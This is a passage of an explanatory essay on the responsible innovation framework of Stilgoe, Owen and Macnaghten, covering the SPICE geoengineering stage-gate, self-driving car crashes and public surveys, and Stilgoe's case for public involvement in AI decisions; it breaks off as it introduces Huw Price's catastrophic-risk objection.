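# The responsible innovation framework of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten and its use for artificial intelligence

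## The 2013 framework and the geoengineering project that tested it

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing science and technology in which researchers, funders, companies and citizens try to shape a new technology while its direction can still be changed. The more usual approach is to wait for a product and then regulate it. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out the best-known academic version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, published in *Research Policy* in 2013. They wrote it for Britain's public research funders, one of which soon turned it into policy, and Stilgoe later applied its ideas to self-driving cars and artificial intelligence.

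All three authors had ties to the institutions they hoped to change. Richard Owen trained as an environmental scientist and worked for the Environment Agency, a British regulator, before he took a chair in responsible innovation at the University of Exeter in 2010. Jack Stilgoe, a research fellow on Owen's grant, works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Phil Macnaghten, a sociologist, sat on a panel that advised the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) on public attitudes. The EPSRC is the main British funder of research in those fields. The University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation* traces the work to Owen's practical experience of what regulation could and could not do.

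### Why regulation tends to arrive late

Regulators mostly judge products, near the end of the process. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, René von Schomberg (2013), a European Commission official, explains that a new product must meet requirements for efficacy, quality and safety before a firm may sell it in Europe. No public body has a matching duty to ask whether the product is worth having, so that question is left to the market. His example is the Dutch electronic patient record, which the government abandoned in 2011 after the senate voted it down over privacy. The project had cost €300 million over fifteen years. Questions such as who owned the data had come up only after engineers had built most of the system, when they were hard to deal with.

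David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, notes that readers remember the dilemma better than Collingridge's purpose in stating it, which was to find ways of governing in spite of it. Collingridge wanted people to look for and reduce whatever makes a technology inflexible, so that they could still correct mistakes when they found them. The 2013 framework follows this line of thought.

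Upstream engagement is the idea that the public should discuss a technology early in research, before its direction is fixed. British researchers in science and technology studies argued for it in the early 2000s, after the European dispute over genetically modified crops. By the time the first shipload of modified soya reached Rotterdam in 1996, campaigners could do little except accept or reject it. Regulators were looking only at its safety, although many of the objections were about the future of farming and who would have a say in it.

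### A definition that leaves the ends open

The phrase "responsible innovation" had no settled meaning when Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten took it up. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2013) conceded in a companion book chapter, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, that it lacked clarity in both concept and practice. The *Research Policy* article defines it as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in ...". This kind of responsibility is forward-looking, unlike blame and liability, which are assigned after the fact and need a known harm and a known culprit. It is also collective, because often no single person causes the harm from a new technology. The sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for arrangements in which everyone does their job and nobody is answerable for the result. "Care" is a more modest aim than control,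 which the authors doubt anyone can have over an uncertain technology.

Von Schomberg's definition is longer and commits to particular values. It describes a transparent process in which innovators and other groups in society become "mutually responsive to each other" in considering whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg bases social desirability on the goals of the Treaty on the European Union, which include sustainable development, social justice, equality between women and men, and a competitive social market economy. He argues, reasonably, that people in modern societies will not agree on one idea of the good life, but have already agreed on these goals through democratic institutions. A funder can therefore use them to define the "right impacts" of research instead of devising its own moral standards.

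Stilgoe and colleagues declined to fix the right impacts in this way. Their commitment is to democracy, and it is "second-order" because it concerns how a society should decide the ends of innovation rather than what those ends should be. The reasoning goes back to the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that technology is a kind of legislation. It sets rules that people live under, so it needs something like the public participation that makes laws legitimate. *Responsible research and innovation*, by Stilgoe and Guston, places this argument among the foundations of the approach. If this argument is right, writing the values down beforehand skips the part that most needs public debate. The three authors also had a practical worry. In a 2012 article quoted in *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016), they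 warned that the European version could become a new label for business as usual, used to ease the way for policies already decided.

Both positions have problems. The treaty's aims are broad enough that backers of a disputed technology can cite competitiveness while its opponents cite the environment, and the treaty does not rank these aims. Under the second-order position, a well-run process may endorse a bad end, and someone committed only to the process has little ground for objecting. This position also depends heavily on the quality of the process, which the rest of the framework addresses.

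### Products, processes and purposes

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used questions that members of the public had already asked to work out what such a process would have to discuss. Macnaghten and the geographer Jason Chilvers had analysed 17 UK public dialogues on science and technology, and Stilgoe and colleagues sorted the recurring concerns into three kinds of question.

Product questions are about the results of research, including how the risks and benefits will be distributed, what other effects are foreseeable, what nobody knows yet and what nobody may ever know. Existing regulation handles some of these questions reasonably well. Process questions are about how the research is done and who runs it, including who sets the standards, who defines what counts as a risk, who takes part and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Purpose questions are about why researchers are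 doing the work, whether their motives are open and in the public interest, who stands to gain and what the alternatives are.

Under ordinary governance, almost nobody is responsible for asking about the purpose of research. Safety assessors are not asked to consider why a project exists, and university ethics committees mainly protect the people who take part in studies. Yet the public raises questions of purpose early. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) lists five questions for scientists that came out of a large British dialogue on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. The first three concerned the purpose of the work, why the scientists wanted to do it and what they would gain.

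### The four dimensions

The framework proper consists of four capacities that the authors want researchers and their institutions to build: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

Anticipation means asking "what if" questions to work out which consequences of a technology are known, likely, plausible or merely possible. It differs from prediction, because a confident forecast tends to entrench one future at the expense of others. Scientific fields already make many such forecasts in their promises to funders. Techniques for anticipation include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), writing several contrasting scenarios, and vision assessment, in which analysts critically examine the promises people make for a technology. The exercise is hard to time, since it has to come early enough to affect the work but late enough that there is something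 definite to discuss. Many scientists are also reluctant to speculate beyond their results, or see the request as an intrusion on their autonomy. Anticipation can backfire too. Stilgoe points to what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls speculative ethics, in which people debate at length what should happen "if" a technology arrives and so help to make its arrival seem inevitable.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe reflexivity as holding a mirror up to one's activities, commitments and assumptions, and remembering that other people may not see the problem in the same terms. This differs from the criticism of methods and data that scientists already do routinely. They insist that it happen in public and that institutions do it as well as individuals. A funder might examine its own belief that a given problem needs a technical solution. Laboratories can bring in social scientists or ethicists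 to work alongside the researchers. Professions can write codes of conduct, or pause a line of research while they think. The main obstacle is an old division of moral labour in which scientists produce knowledge and somebody else answers for its use, because researchers who accept it will regard most of these questions as someone else's job.

Inclusion brings stakeholders and ordinary citizens into the discussion. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences do this by giving a small group of lay people time, evidence and access to experts; a cheaper method is to appoint lay members to expert committees. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten borrow three tests for such exercises from the French sociologist Michel Callon and colleagues: how early the organisers consult people, how diverse the group is, and how serious and sustained the discussion is. The obstacles include doubt about whether a few dozen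 citizens can speak for anyone else, and the power of the organisers. They usually choose the question, and if they have already decided to go ahead, they can use the event to win acceptance. British dialogues also typically had no connection to any response from policymakers or scientists, as Stilgoe notes in the 2015 article.

Responsiveness, the capacity to change the shape or direction of innovation as knowledge and public values change, is meant to repair that. A funder can use a stage-gate, a decision point where a project must meet stated criteria before its next stage may begin. Designers can build a value such as privacy into a system from the start (value-sensitive design), and inventors can choose forms of intellectual property that keep a technology open to others. The obstacles are mostly outside any one laboratory. Patents, technical standards, national technology "roadmaps"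 and funders' habits commit people to a direction, and a willing researcher can do little about them alone.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten argue that institutions have to take on all four dimensions together. Without responsiveness, a public dialogue produces only a report. If experts anticipate on their own, they will consider only the futures that have already occurred to them. Stilgoe and his colleagues also acknowledge that the dimensions can conflict. When discussion of the long-term future of nanotechnology drew in a wider public, some scientists resisted in order to defend their autonomy or the directions they had already chosen. Timing can also cause conflict because careful inclusion is slow, and the opportunity to change a project may close in the meantime, as happened in the geoengineering project on which they tried out their ideas.

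### The SPICE balloon test

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for around two years. Some scientists have suggested imitating this effect by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British research project on that idea, led by Matt Watson, an earth scientist at Bristol.

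The project came out of a "sandpit", a five-day workshop in March 2010 where researchers who had often never met developed proposals together and competed for the same money. The EPSRC and its partners wanted a broad group, but they selected only two social scientists, and the national funder of social science did not take part. They asked the head of Friends of the Earth Scotland to open the event with a provocative talk about ethics. A senior academic who took part told Murphy and colleagues that the ethical discussion got lost, and that wider scrutiny came up only "right at the final hurdle", when the funders "realised what they'd funded".

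SPICE was mostly modelling and laboratory work, but one part was an outdoor test. A team led from Cambridge by the engineer Hugh Hunt was to float a helium balloon on a one-kilometre tether above a deserted field, pump about 150 litres of water up a hose and release it as a fine mist. The test could have no effect on the climate. The engineers wanted to know how a balloon and its tether move in the wind, at a twentieth of the scale a real system would need.

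The funders decided that this test, and only this test, had to pass a stage-gate. Owen wrote the criteria. There were five, and the team had to show that it had:

- identified the risks, with plans to keep them at an acceptable level;
- complied with the relevant regulations;
- a clear way of communicating the nature and purpose of the project;
- described future applications and impacts, with mechanisms for reviewing them;
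- mechanisms for understanding the views of the public and stakeholders.

Macnaghten chaired the panel, which met the team on 15 June 2011. The other members were an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer, the sociologist Brian Wynne, and Duncan McLaren, the campaigner who had spoken at the sandpit. The panel judged that the team had met the criteria on risk and regulation. It asked for more work on communication, on applications and impacts, and on public and stakeholder views. The team could answer the earlier questions about the product but had much less to say about purposes.

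Owen, who watched, recalled scientists "having to wrestle with these ethical and social issues for the first time". Another person in the room remembered that one scientist was very frustrated and wondered why it was their job to answer. Watson found the process exhausting but fair and rigorous.

The formal outcome was "pass pending", which people interpreted differently. One panel member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel and the EPSRC had agreed that failing any criterion would mean failing overall, which created some pressure to avoid the word "fail". Watson wrote the next day that the team had passed, subject to further effort. On 14 September the universities and one of the funders announced that the test would probably go ahead within months, and cited the stage-gate as evidence of responsible conduct. Later that month the funders postponed the test so that the team could consult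 stakeholders. On 26 September a coalition of more than 50 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote to the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, objecting to the experiment.

The consultation consisted of 29 interviews, 12 of them with environmental and humanitarian groups and 11 with scientists, and a workshop for 15 people. The interviewers chose people who were critical but constructive, so the results do not represent public opinion at large. Stilgoe and colleagues report that nearly everyone accepted that the test posed no direct environmental risk, but nearly everyone still found it contentious. "The purpose was the problem," one interviewee said. Others saw the test as a step towards deployment, whatever the balloon itself did. David Keith, the most prominent geoengineering researcher of the time, criticised the test too. He called it a misguided place to begin, because it looked for a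 cheaper way to lift material into the stratosphere when cost was not the problem. He thought the hard questions were who would control such a system and what it would do to the environment.

This is good evidence for Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's claim that risk assessment and ethics review leave something out, since SPICE had passed both without difficulty. It also exposes a weakness in any attempt to govern the purposes of research, because if scrutiny follows the declared purpose, researchers have a reason to declare a less controversial one. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time. E-PEACE was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but it did not carry the label and received less attention.

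Then the team learned of a patent application. Physics World reported in *geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that Peter Davidson, a consultant, had filed it with Hunt and another Cambridge engineer before anyone proposed SPICE. According to the article, the application covered the apparatus for delivering the particles. The Conversation added in *geoengineering trial cancelled more regulation needed* that the funders had known of the interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant, and that nobody suggested impropriety. But many of the team, including Watson, heard the details only a year into the project and were uncomfortable.

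In May 2012 the team called off the test. (Murphy and colleagues give 17 October, the date of a later EPSRC update.) Accounts differ on how far the framework caused this. In the statements collected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson said that no international rules existed for such experiments, that the patent application needed sorting out, and that proper discussion of both would take so long that the results would lose their value to the project. Hunt said that the EPSRC, whose money it was, had not given the go-ahead and that the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, said that the test had never cleared its stage-gate and that this alone was reason enough to postpone it.

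These accounts are more compatible than they may seem. The stage-gate delayed the test, backed by the funder's control of the money, but the panel never met again and so never ruled against it. During the delay, the arguments about governance and patents gained influence. This effect was real but smaller than the University of Exeter implies when it presents SPICE as demonstrating the concept's value. The rest of the project went ahead almost as planned, and Hunt's group flew kites to study the tether.

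Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten admit a serious limit. The review came after the funders had chosen the project, so the panel could not ask whether the research should be done at all, or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. The framework is supposed to raise these questions of purpose. At least one panel member felt this limit at the time. He had expected to review a geoengineering technology but was reviewing a balloon instead, and afterwards he asked the EPSRC to let the panel "review something meaningful" next time.

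The *Research Policy* article is largely Owen and Macnaghten's account of their own intervention, since one had designed the stage-gate and the other had chaired the panel. Watson, who led SPICE, co-wrote Stilgoe's later study of the stakeholder interviews. Murphy and colleagues conducted their own interviews partly because all earlier critical reflections on the case had come from scholars directly involved in it. They describe more confusion about what the panel was for and what it had decided, and one EPSRC interviewee called the episode "the SPICE trauma".

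## Self-driving cars as Stilgoe's test of who steers innovation

After the SPICE balloon, Stilgoe turned to self-driving cars, which private companies were developing with their own money and testing on public roads. No research council could withhold funding at a stage-gate, and the people around the test vehicles had not agreed to take part. His short book for a general audience, *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020), begins with one of those people.

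### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. one night in March 2018, a Volvo travelling at 38 miles per hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car with a computer in control. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the computer and take over if anything went wrong. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

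The local police blamed both women, Herzberg because she should not have been in the road and Vasquez because she had apparently been watching a television show on her phone. The police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 40 feet short of Herzberg. Stilgoe accepts all this but argues that it explains too little. Uber believed it was in a race with other manufacturers and had chosen to test quickly and cheaply. The car's sensors detected an object six seconds before the crash, but the software failed to identify it. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), Uber had also deactivated the car's emergency braking system.

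The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport disasters, later concluded that the software's failure to allow for jaywalkers, which Stilgoe's book and Fortune (2019) both report, played no part in the crash, according to the blog post *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*. The board blamed Uber's safety culture and Vasquez's inattention and, to a lesser degree, Herzberg's impaired state. If anything, this supports Stilgoe's argument, because a company's safety culture is the kind of distant cause he wanted investigators to look for. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also lists limited public oversight among the failures.

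Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator takes the blame when a larger system fails.

### From disruption to the "collaborative state"

Stilgoe next argues that people steer innovation by deciding which problem to solve, who pays and where to test. Companies and journalists often describe self-driving cars as inevitable, as if society could only prepare for them. Stilgoe argues that this talk hides the decisions and protects the people who make them.

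Stilgoe then criticises the Silicon Valley model of disruption, in which a company releases a product early, grows fast and deals with the consequences later. Sebastian Bornschlegl, then a student of science and technology studies in Vienna, sets out Stilgoe's objections in a review, *Let us take over!*. Companies describe harms as side effects when the harms often follow from how they make money, as with Facebook and privacy. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following programmers' rules, favours firms with the most data and computing power, so a few firms end up in control. Regulators tend to act only after somebody dies. Stilgoe argues that, without outside involvement, new technology will usually widen inequality. For example, self-driving taxis would let Uber replace its poorly paid drivers.

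Stilgoe's alternative is the "collaborative state", in which governments help set the direction of innovation from the start, involve the public, and treat policy as a series of experiments that they revise as they learn. His model is the way Britain's National Health Service governs new medicine. He acknowledges that experiments conducted in public raise an ethical difficulty, because members of the public become their subjects.

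Bornschlegl finds Stilgoe's account of the problem convincing but his solution vague, objecting that a government may deliberately leave an industry unregulated to please investors, and that public participation exercises may only confirm what the experts running them already thought. Both objections are fair. Arizona had welcomed Uber's tests, so the state in Stilgoe's opening example contributed to the problem. Britain's health service is also an unusually favourable model, because it pays for most of the country's health care and can refuse to buy a treatment. A transport ministry cannot put that kind of pressure on a car company and has to rely on law.

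### Why "autonomous" vehicles are not autonomous

Stilgoe thinks developers misdescribe self-driving technology when they promise, as they often do, a computer that will replace the driver and leave everything else as it is. For *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* (2021), Chris Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed 50 people anonymously between 2019 and 2021, for about an hour each. Sixteen worked in research and development at self-driving companies, eleven were academic technologists and six came from car manufacturers. Most of the others were researchers or policymakers. The interviews were part of Driverless Futures?, a project that Stilgoe led with British public funding.

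In private, the interviewees described many things that the vehicles depend on, which Tennant and Stilgoe call "attachments". Most developers map an area to the centimetre before their cars drive there. One interviewee said that if a windstorm tilted a traffic light so that it no longer matched the map, the car would stop. Software that has learned to follow white lines can fail where the paint has worn away. The cars also depend on people whom passengers never see, including remote operators who help in difficult situations and workers who label the data. One company had 100 people in India labelling laser scans. Pedestrians and cyclists also have to behave roughly as the software predicts.

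Developers dealt with these attachments in different ways. Some hoped to overcome them by "brute force", with ever more data, and felt that relying on detailed maps was like cheating. Others kept their cars inside areas they had mapped and tested. A more pragmatic group wanted to change the surroundings, for instance with traffic lights that transmit their status to the car. In an interview for the Wilson Center's *Smart Infrastructure for Smart Cars*, Stilgoe warned that streets designed around automated vehicles might be worse for cyclists and pedestrians and very hard to change back, which was Collingridge's worry about inflexible technologies.

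Stilgoe also objects to the word "autonomous" on political grounds. Following Langdon Winner, he argues that if people think of a technology as having its own momentum, they will not think to debate its purposes. His case is strongest against the promise of a car that can drive anywhere, and weaker against the ordinary engineering sense of the word, a vehicle that steers without a human at the controls. Human drivers also need roads, signs and predictable road users, so a car's need for them does not show that it isn't driving itself.

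### What a company learns and what society learns

Before Herzberg's death, Stilgoe had studied another fatal crash in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018). In May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The car failed to detect a white truck crossing its path and hit it at 74 miles per hour, killing Brown. His hands had been off the wheel for 37 of the 37.5 minutes he had used Autopilot.

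Stilgoe asks who learned what from the crash. Tesla collects driving data from all its cars, uses it to improve the software and sends the update to every car, a process it calls "fleet learning". Afterwards the company made its cars rely more on radar, which is better than a camera at picking out a white truck against a bright sky. It also required drivers to touch the wheel more often, and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip if they ignored the warnings.

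Stilgoe defines social learning as the way society and its institutions make sense of something new. After a crash, this would include regulators, rival companies and other road users finding out what went wrong and changing rules, designs or habits. It would also include addressing questions that updating software cannot resolve, such as whether the name "Autopilot" misled drivers or what standard of safety the public should demand.

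Tesla could improve its product without much of this. The NTSB could tell from Tesla's data that the car had not detected the truck, but not why. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, mainly recommended that drivers read the manual. (The NTSB was tougher, and faulted a design that had let Brown disengage for so long.) Stilgoe calls this pattern the "privatization of learning". Official reporting did little to correct it. Tesla reported to California 550 miles driven by four test cars in 2016, while by its own count its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot.

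His main remedy is for companies to share data, as airlines do after accidents. He made the same case to a wider audience in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, and *How Driverless Cars Think*, a published response, supported data sharing. Car companies reply that their data is valuable and that they should have to share it only where safety is at stake. They have a point, since a company will be less keen to pay for millions of test miles if its rivals get the results free. But the exception for safety would cover crashes and near misses, which are what outsiders most need to know about.

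### What the public wanted

The British government tried a form of social learning in 2018, before self-driving cars were common. It commissioned a public dialogue through Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme that involves citizens in discussions of science policy. Skye McCool describes the design in *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (2019), where CAV stands for "connected and automated vehicle". About 30 people in each of five places (Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes) attended three workshops between October and December. They questioned specialists and policymakers, and in three of the places some participants tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car.

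Most workshop participants were positive about what the technology might do, especially for disabled people, but doubted that the benefits would arrive. They asked whether the vehicles would be safe, whether everyone would have access to them, who would be in control, and how the change would come about. When they got answers, they asked harder questions. Stilgoe, who helped design and run the workshops, says the organisers treated people as citizens rather than potential consumers.

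The organisers did not fully follow this through. The original plan included a question about government's role in developing and deploying the technology, but according to McCool, the team gave it lower priority after talking to policy officials, to make time for discussing shared ownership and shared rides. Many participants thought automation would come whatever the public wanted, but that they should be able to influence how. The dialogue was therefore better for finding out participants' conditions for the technology than for discussing whether to pursue it, a limit it shared with the SPICE stage-gate.

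Surveys reached many more people in less depth. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online survey of 4,860 members of the British public at the end of 2021. Some 58% would be uncomfortable using a self-driving vehicle and 55% sharing the road with one. Discomfort was lower among 1,890 Americans surveyed in early 2022, at 53% and 46%. Tennant and colleagues also put a shorter set of questions to 80 people with a professional or personal interest in the technology, whom they loosely call experts. The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed.

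| | UK public | US public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle | 24% | 28% | 68% |
| Comfortable sharing the road with one | 26% | 29% | 65% |
| It must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself | 86% | 79% | 46% |
| Companies must be able to explain what their vehicles do | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| Self-driving vehicles may sometimes break the formal rules of the road | 17% | 28% | 57% |
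| A lack of human common sense will limit how well they drive | 60% | 53% | 31% |

Labelling produced one of the widest gaps between the experts and the public. Some developers fear that if people can recognise a self-driving car, they will exploit its caution by stepping out in front of it. Members of the public want to know whether a car is driving itself, which Herzberg could not tell. The two groups also disagreed about who should decide. In the British report, 66% thought that self-driving vehicles should arrive only with the support of a clear majority of the public (Tennant and colleagues give the figure as 76% in their report on the experts), while 69% of the experts who worked on the technology disagreed. Yet the experts did not oppose regulation: 77% rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate the vehicles, compared with 30% of the British public.

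These survey results have several limitations. The public respondents came from commercial online panels, which may differ from the population in ways that weighting by age and gender does not correct. The experts were a convenience sample recruited through the researchers' contacts and two Reddit groups, and almost 90% of them were men. The wording of the questions also mattered. Of the British respondents, 52% said the technology should be developed, although most of them did not want to ride in it. Nearly everyone was imagining an experience they had never had, so the answers are a poor guide to what people would do if a cheap, reliable service became available near them.

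### Familiarity, delay and the robotaxis

Supporters of the technology have long replied that people distrust what they have not tried. Tennant and colleagues reject this, and conclude that greater awareness or information will not resolve public discomfort. Their data cannot show this, because only three of the 152 people they surveyed around Phoenix, Arizona, where driverless taxis were already running, had ridden in one. The Sciencewise dialogue has slightly better evidence. After riding in a pod at ten miles an hour, some participants thought that full automation was further away than they had supposed.

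A more serious objection is that delay kills people. After Brown's death, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told a journalist to "do the bloody math", claiming that Autopilot would save about half a million lives a year if every car had it. He later said that writers who put people off autonomous vehicles were killing people. Stilgoe answers that people reasonably care not only about the total number of deaths but also about who controls a risk, whether it is fair, and whether it could produce new kinds of disaster, such as a software fault across a whole fleet. This is true, but the total still matters, and when Stilgoe wrote there was little evidence about what it would be.

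By spring 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The distance is not yet long enough to compare deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over it. But the fall in serious injuries is large, so keeping such cars off the road would mean more people seriously hurt, a harm that Stilgoe's early work did not have to weigh.

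This does not mean that Musk was right. His calculation was about Autopilot, which needs an attentive human, and his forecasts were poor. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised robotaxis for the following year. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo got further by mapping one city at a time and keeping remote staff on hand, which broadly fits Stilgoe's account of attachments. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do.

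Haste has also caused delays. Uber suspended its tests after Herzberg's death and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

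Public opinion of self-driving cars has changed less than the technology. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, the share of US drivers who said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 68% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, when only 13% said they would trust one. A good safety record has therefore not been enough to reassure most drivers. Most of those surveyed had never used a self-driving vehicle, so the survey cannot show whether using one would change their minds.

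Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, before it had a robotaxi industry. The Act makes a company answerable for how its vehicle drives, and bans marketing that could lead people to think an ordinary car can drive itself. It also provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to learn from them and not to assign blame, which is close to what Stilgoe had asked for in 2018. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Of the British respondents, 61% had wanted a higher standard, saying that the vehicles should be much safer than the safest human driver or should never cause a serious collision. In June 2025 the government brought forward the first commercial pilots to spring 2026, with the rest of the Act to follow in late 2027. A company needs the consent of the local licensing authority to run a taxi-like service, so councils can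 refuse.

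## Stilgoe's case for public decisions on AI, and the opposing views

The companies that build large AI models decide what to build, when to release it and, for the most part, how it behaves. In editorials for the journal *Science* in 2023 and 2024, and in lectures, Stilgoe argued for giving the public a part in these decisions. He has a stake in the debate. He is a deputy chair at Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, according to the University of Edinburgh's notice of *Implications and inferences* (2026), a keynote he gave there that February on rethinking responsible innovation in AI.

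### The Weizenbaum test

In *We Need a Weizenbaum Test for AI* (2023), Stilgoe proposed a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human being. The Turing test is about what a machine can do. Stilgoe wanted to judge the "public value" of an AI technology by its effects in the world. He named his test after Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became a critic of his own field. IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023) lists its six questions, which are in substance:

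- Who benefits?
- Who pays the costs?
- What does the technology mean for later generations?
- What does it mean for economies and international security, and for people's sense of what being human is?
- Can society reverse it?
- What limits should there be on its use?

Most of these are questions about purpose, like those in the 2013 framework, and the one about reversal comes from Collingridge. Some have fairly definite answers. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot from its website but cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

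IGC Publishing objects that this is not a test, because it has no grading scale and depends on unexamined moral judgements, so two people could apply it to the same system and reach opposite results. This is a fair criticism of the word "test", but Stilgoe and his co-authors had deliberately left such answers open in the 2013 framework. A bigger practical problem is that nobody has the job of asking the questions. The panel that reviewed the SPICE balloon at least had written criteria and a funder who could withhold the money.

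Stilgoe took up this lack of responsibility in *The organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (2024), a public lecture at the University of York. According to Jennifer Chubb's write-up for the university, *Responsible AI is not an answer but a question*, he described deepfakes and copyright disputes as symptoms of a system in which a few companies hold the power and avoid the responsibility. Many developers pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) without working out whether anyone needs it. Stilgoe also called "responsible AI" something of a sales pitch, and said his own programme treats it as a question.

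Chubb describes the system as "a deliberate arrangement where accountability is absent". This goes further than Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility, which doesn't require a deliberate plan. Uber's crash in Arizona, which Stilgoe used as an example, fits Beck's idea better because accountability could be absent without anyone involved intending it.

### Schmidt and the expertise objection

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued against outside control of AI on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible", because the technology was too new and too hard. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reports his worry that premature government rules are always restrictive. He preferred an agreement among the leading companies to avoid "a race to the bottom".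 According to Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*, he added that nobody in government could get it right.

Collingridge's dilemma, the starting point of Stilgoe's own framework, gives this view some support. While a system is new, the people who run it know the most about it. If a new model can surprise its own developers, a rule that outsiders wrote a year earlier may well address the wrong problem.

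In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help* (2024), Stilgoe replies that if AI will be the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is "too important to be left to technology companies". He means that a very small group of people is making decisions that affect everyone. This explains why the public has a stake in AI, but it doesn't answer Schmidt's point about competence, because people can have a stake in a decision without being good at making it.

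A better answer is that outsiders do depend on insiders to tell them what a model can do, but engineers have no special training in judging whether cheaper services are worth the loss of certain jobs. Members of a public panel make this argument in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), saying that they are not technology experts but are "experts in our own lives". In Connected by Data's *AI Funders Conference* (2026), the organisers of another panel, the People's Panel on AI, report that people given expert facilitators and time to learn quickly formed nuanced views. Neither source is independent, because the organisers were assessing their own event and the first panel advised a project of Responsible AI UK, where Stilgoe holds his post.

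*AI and democratic publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, provides stronger evidence. It draws on David Robinson's book about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. The weight given to age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families joined them, and the group eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept. So lay people can help to design a technical system when the dispute is about fairness, which makes Schmidt's worry about understanding look weaker. But the compromise took a decade, and AI companies replace their models far faster than that, so the worry about pace looks stronger.

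Schmidt soon came to favor a larger role for governments. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), by October 2023 he was warning of extreme risks if the leading AI firms faced no guardrails, and he said that governments would need to lead on regulation, although this would be hard. This position still leaves the decisions to officials rather than to a panel of citizens.

### Price and the catastrophic-risk objection

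In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised people who dismiss the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

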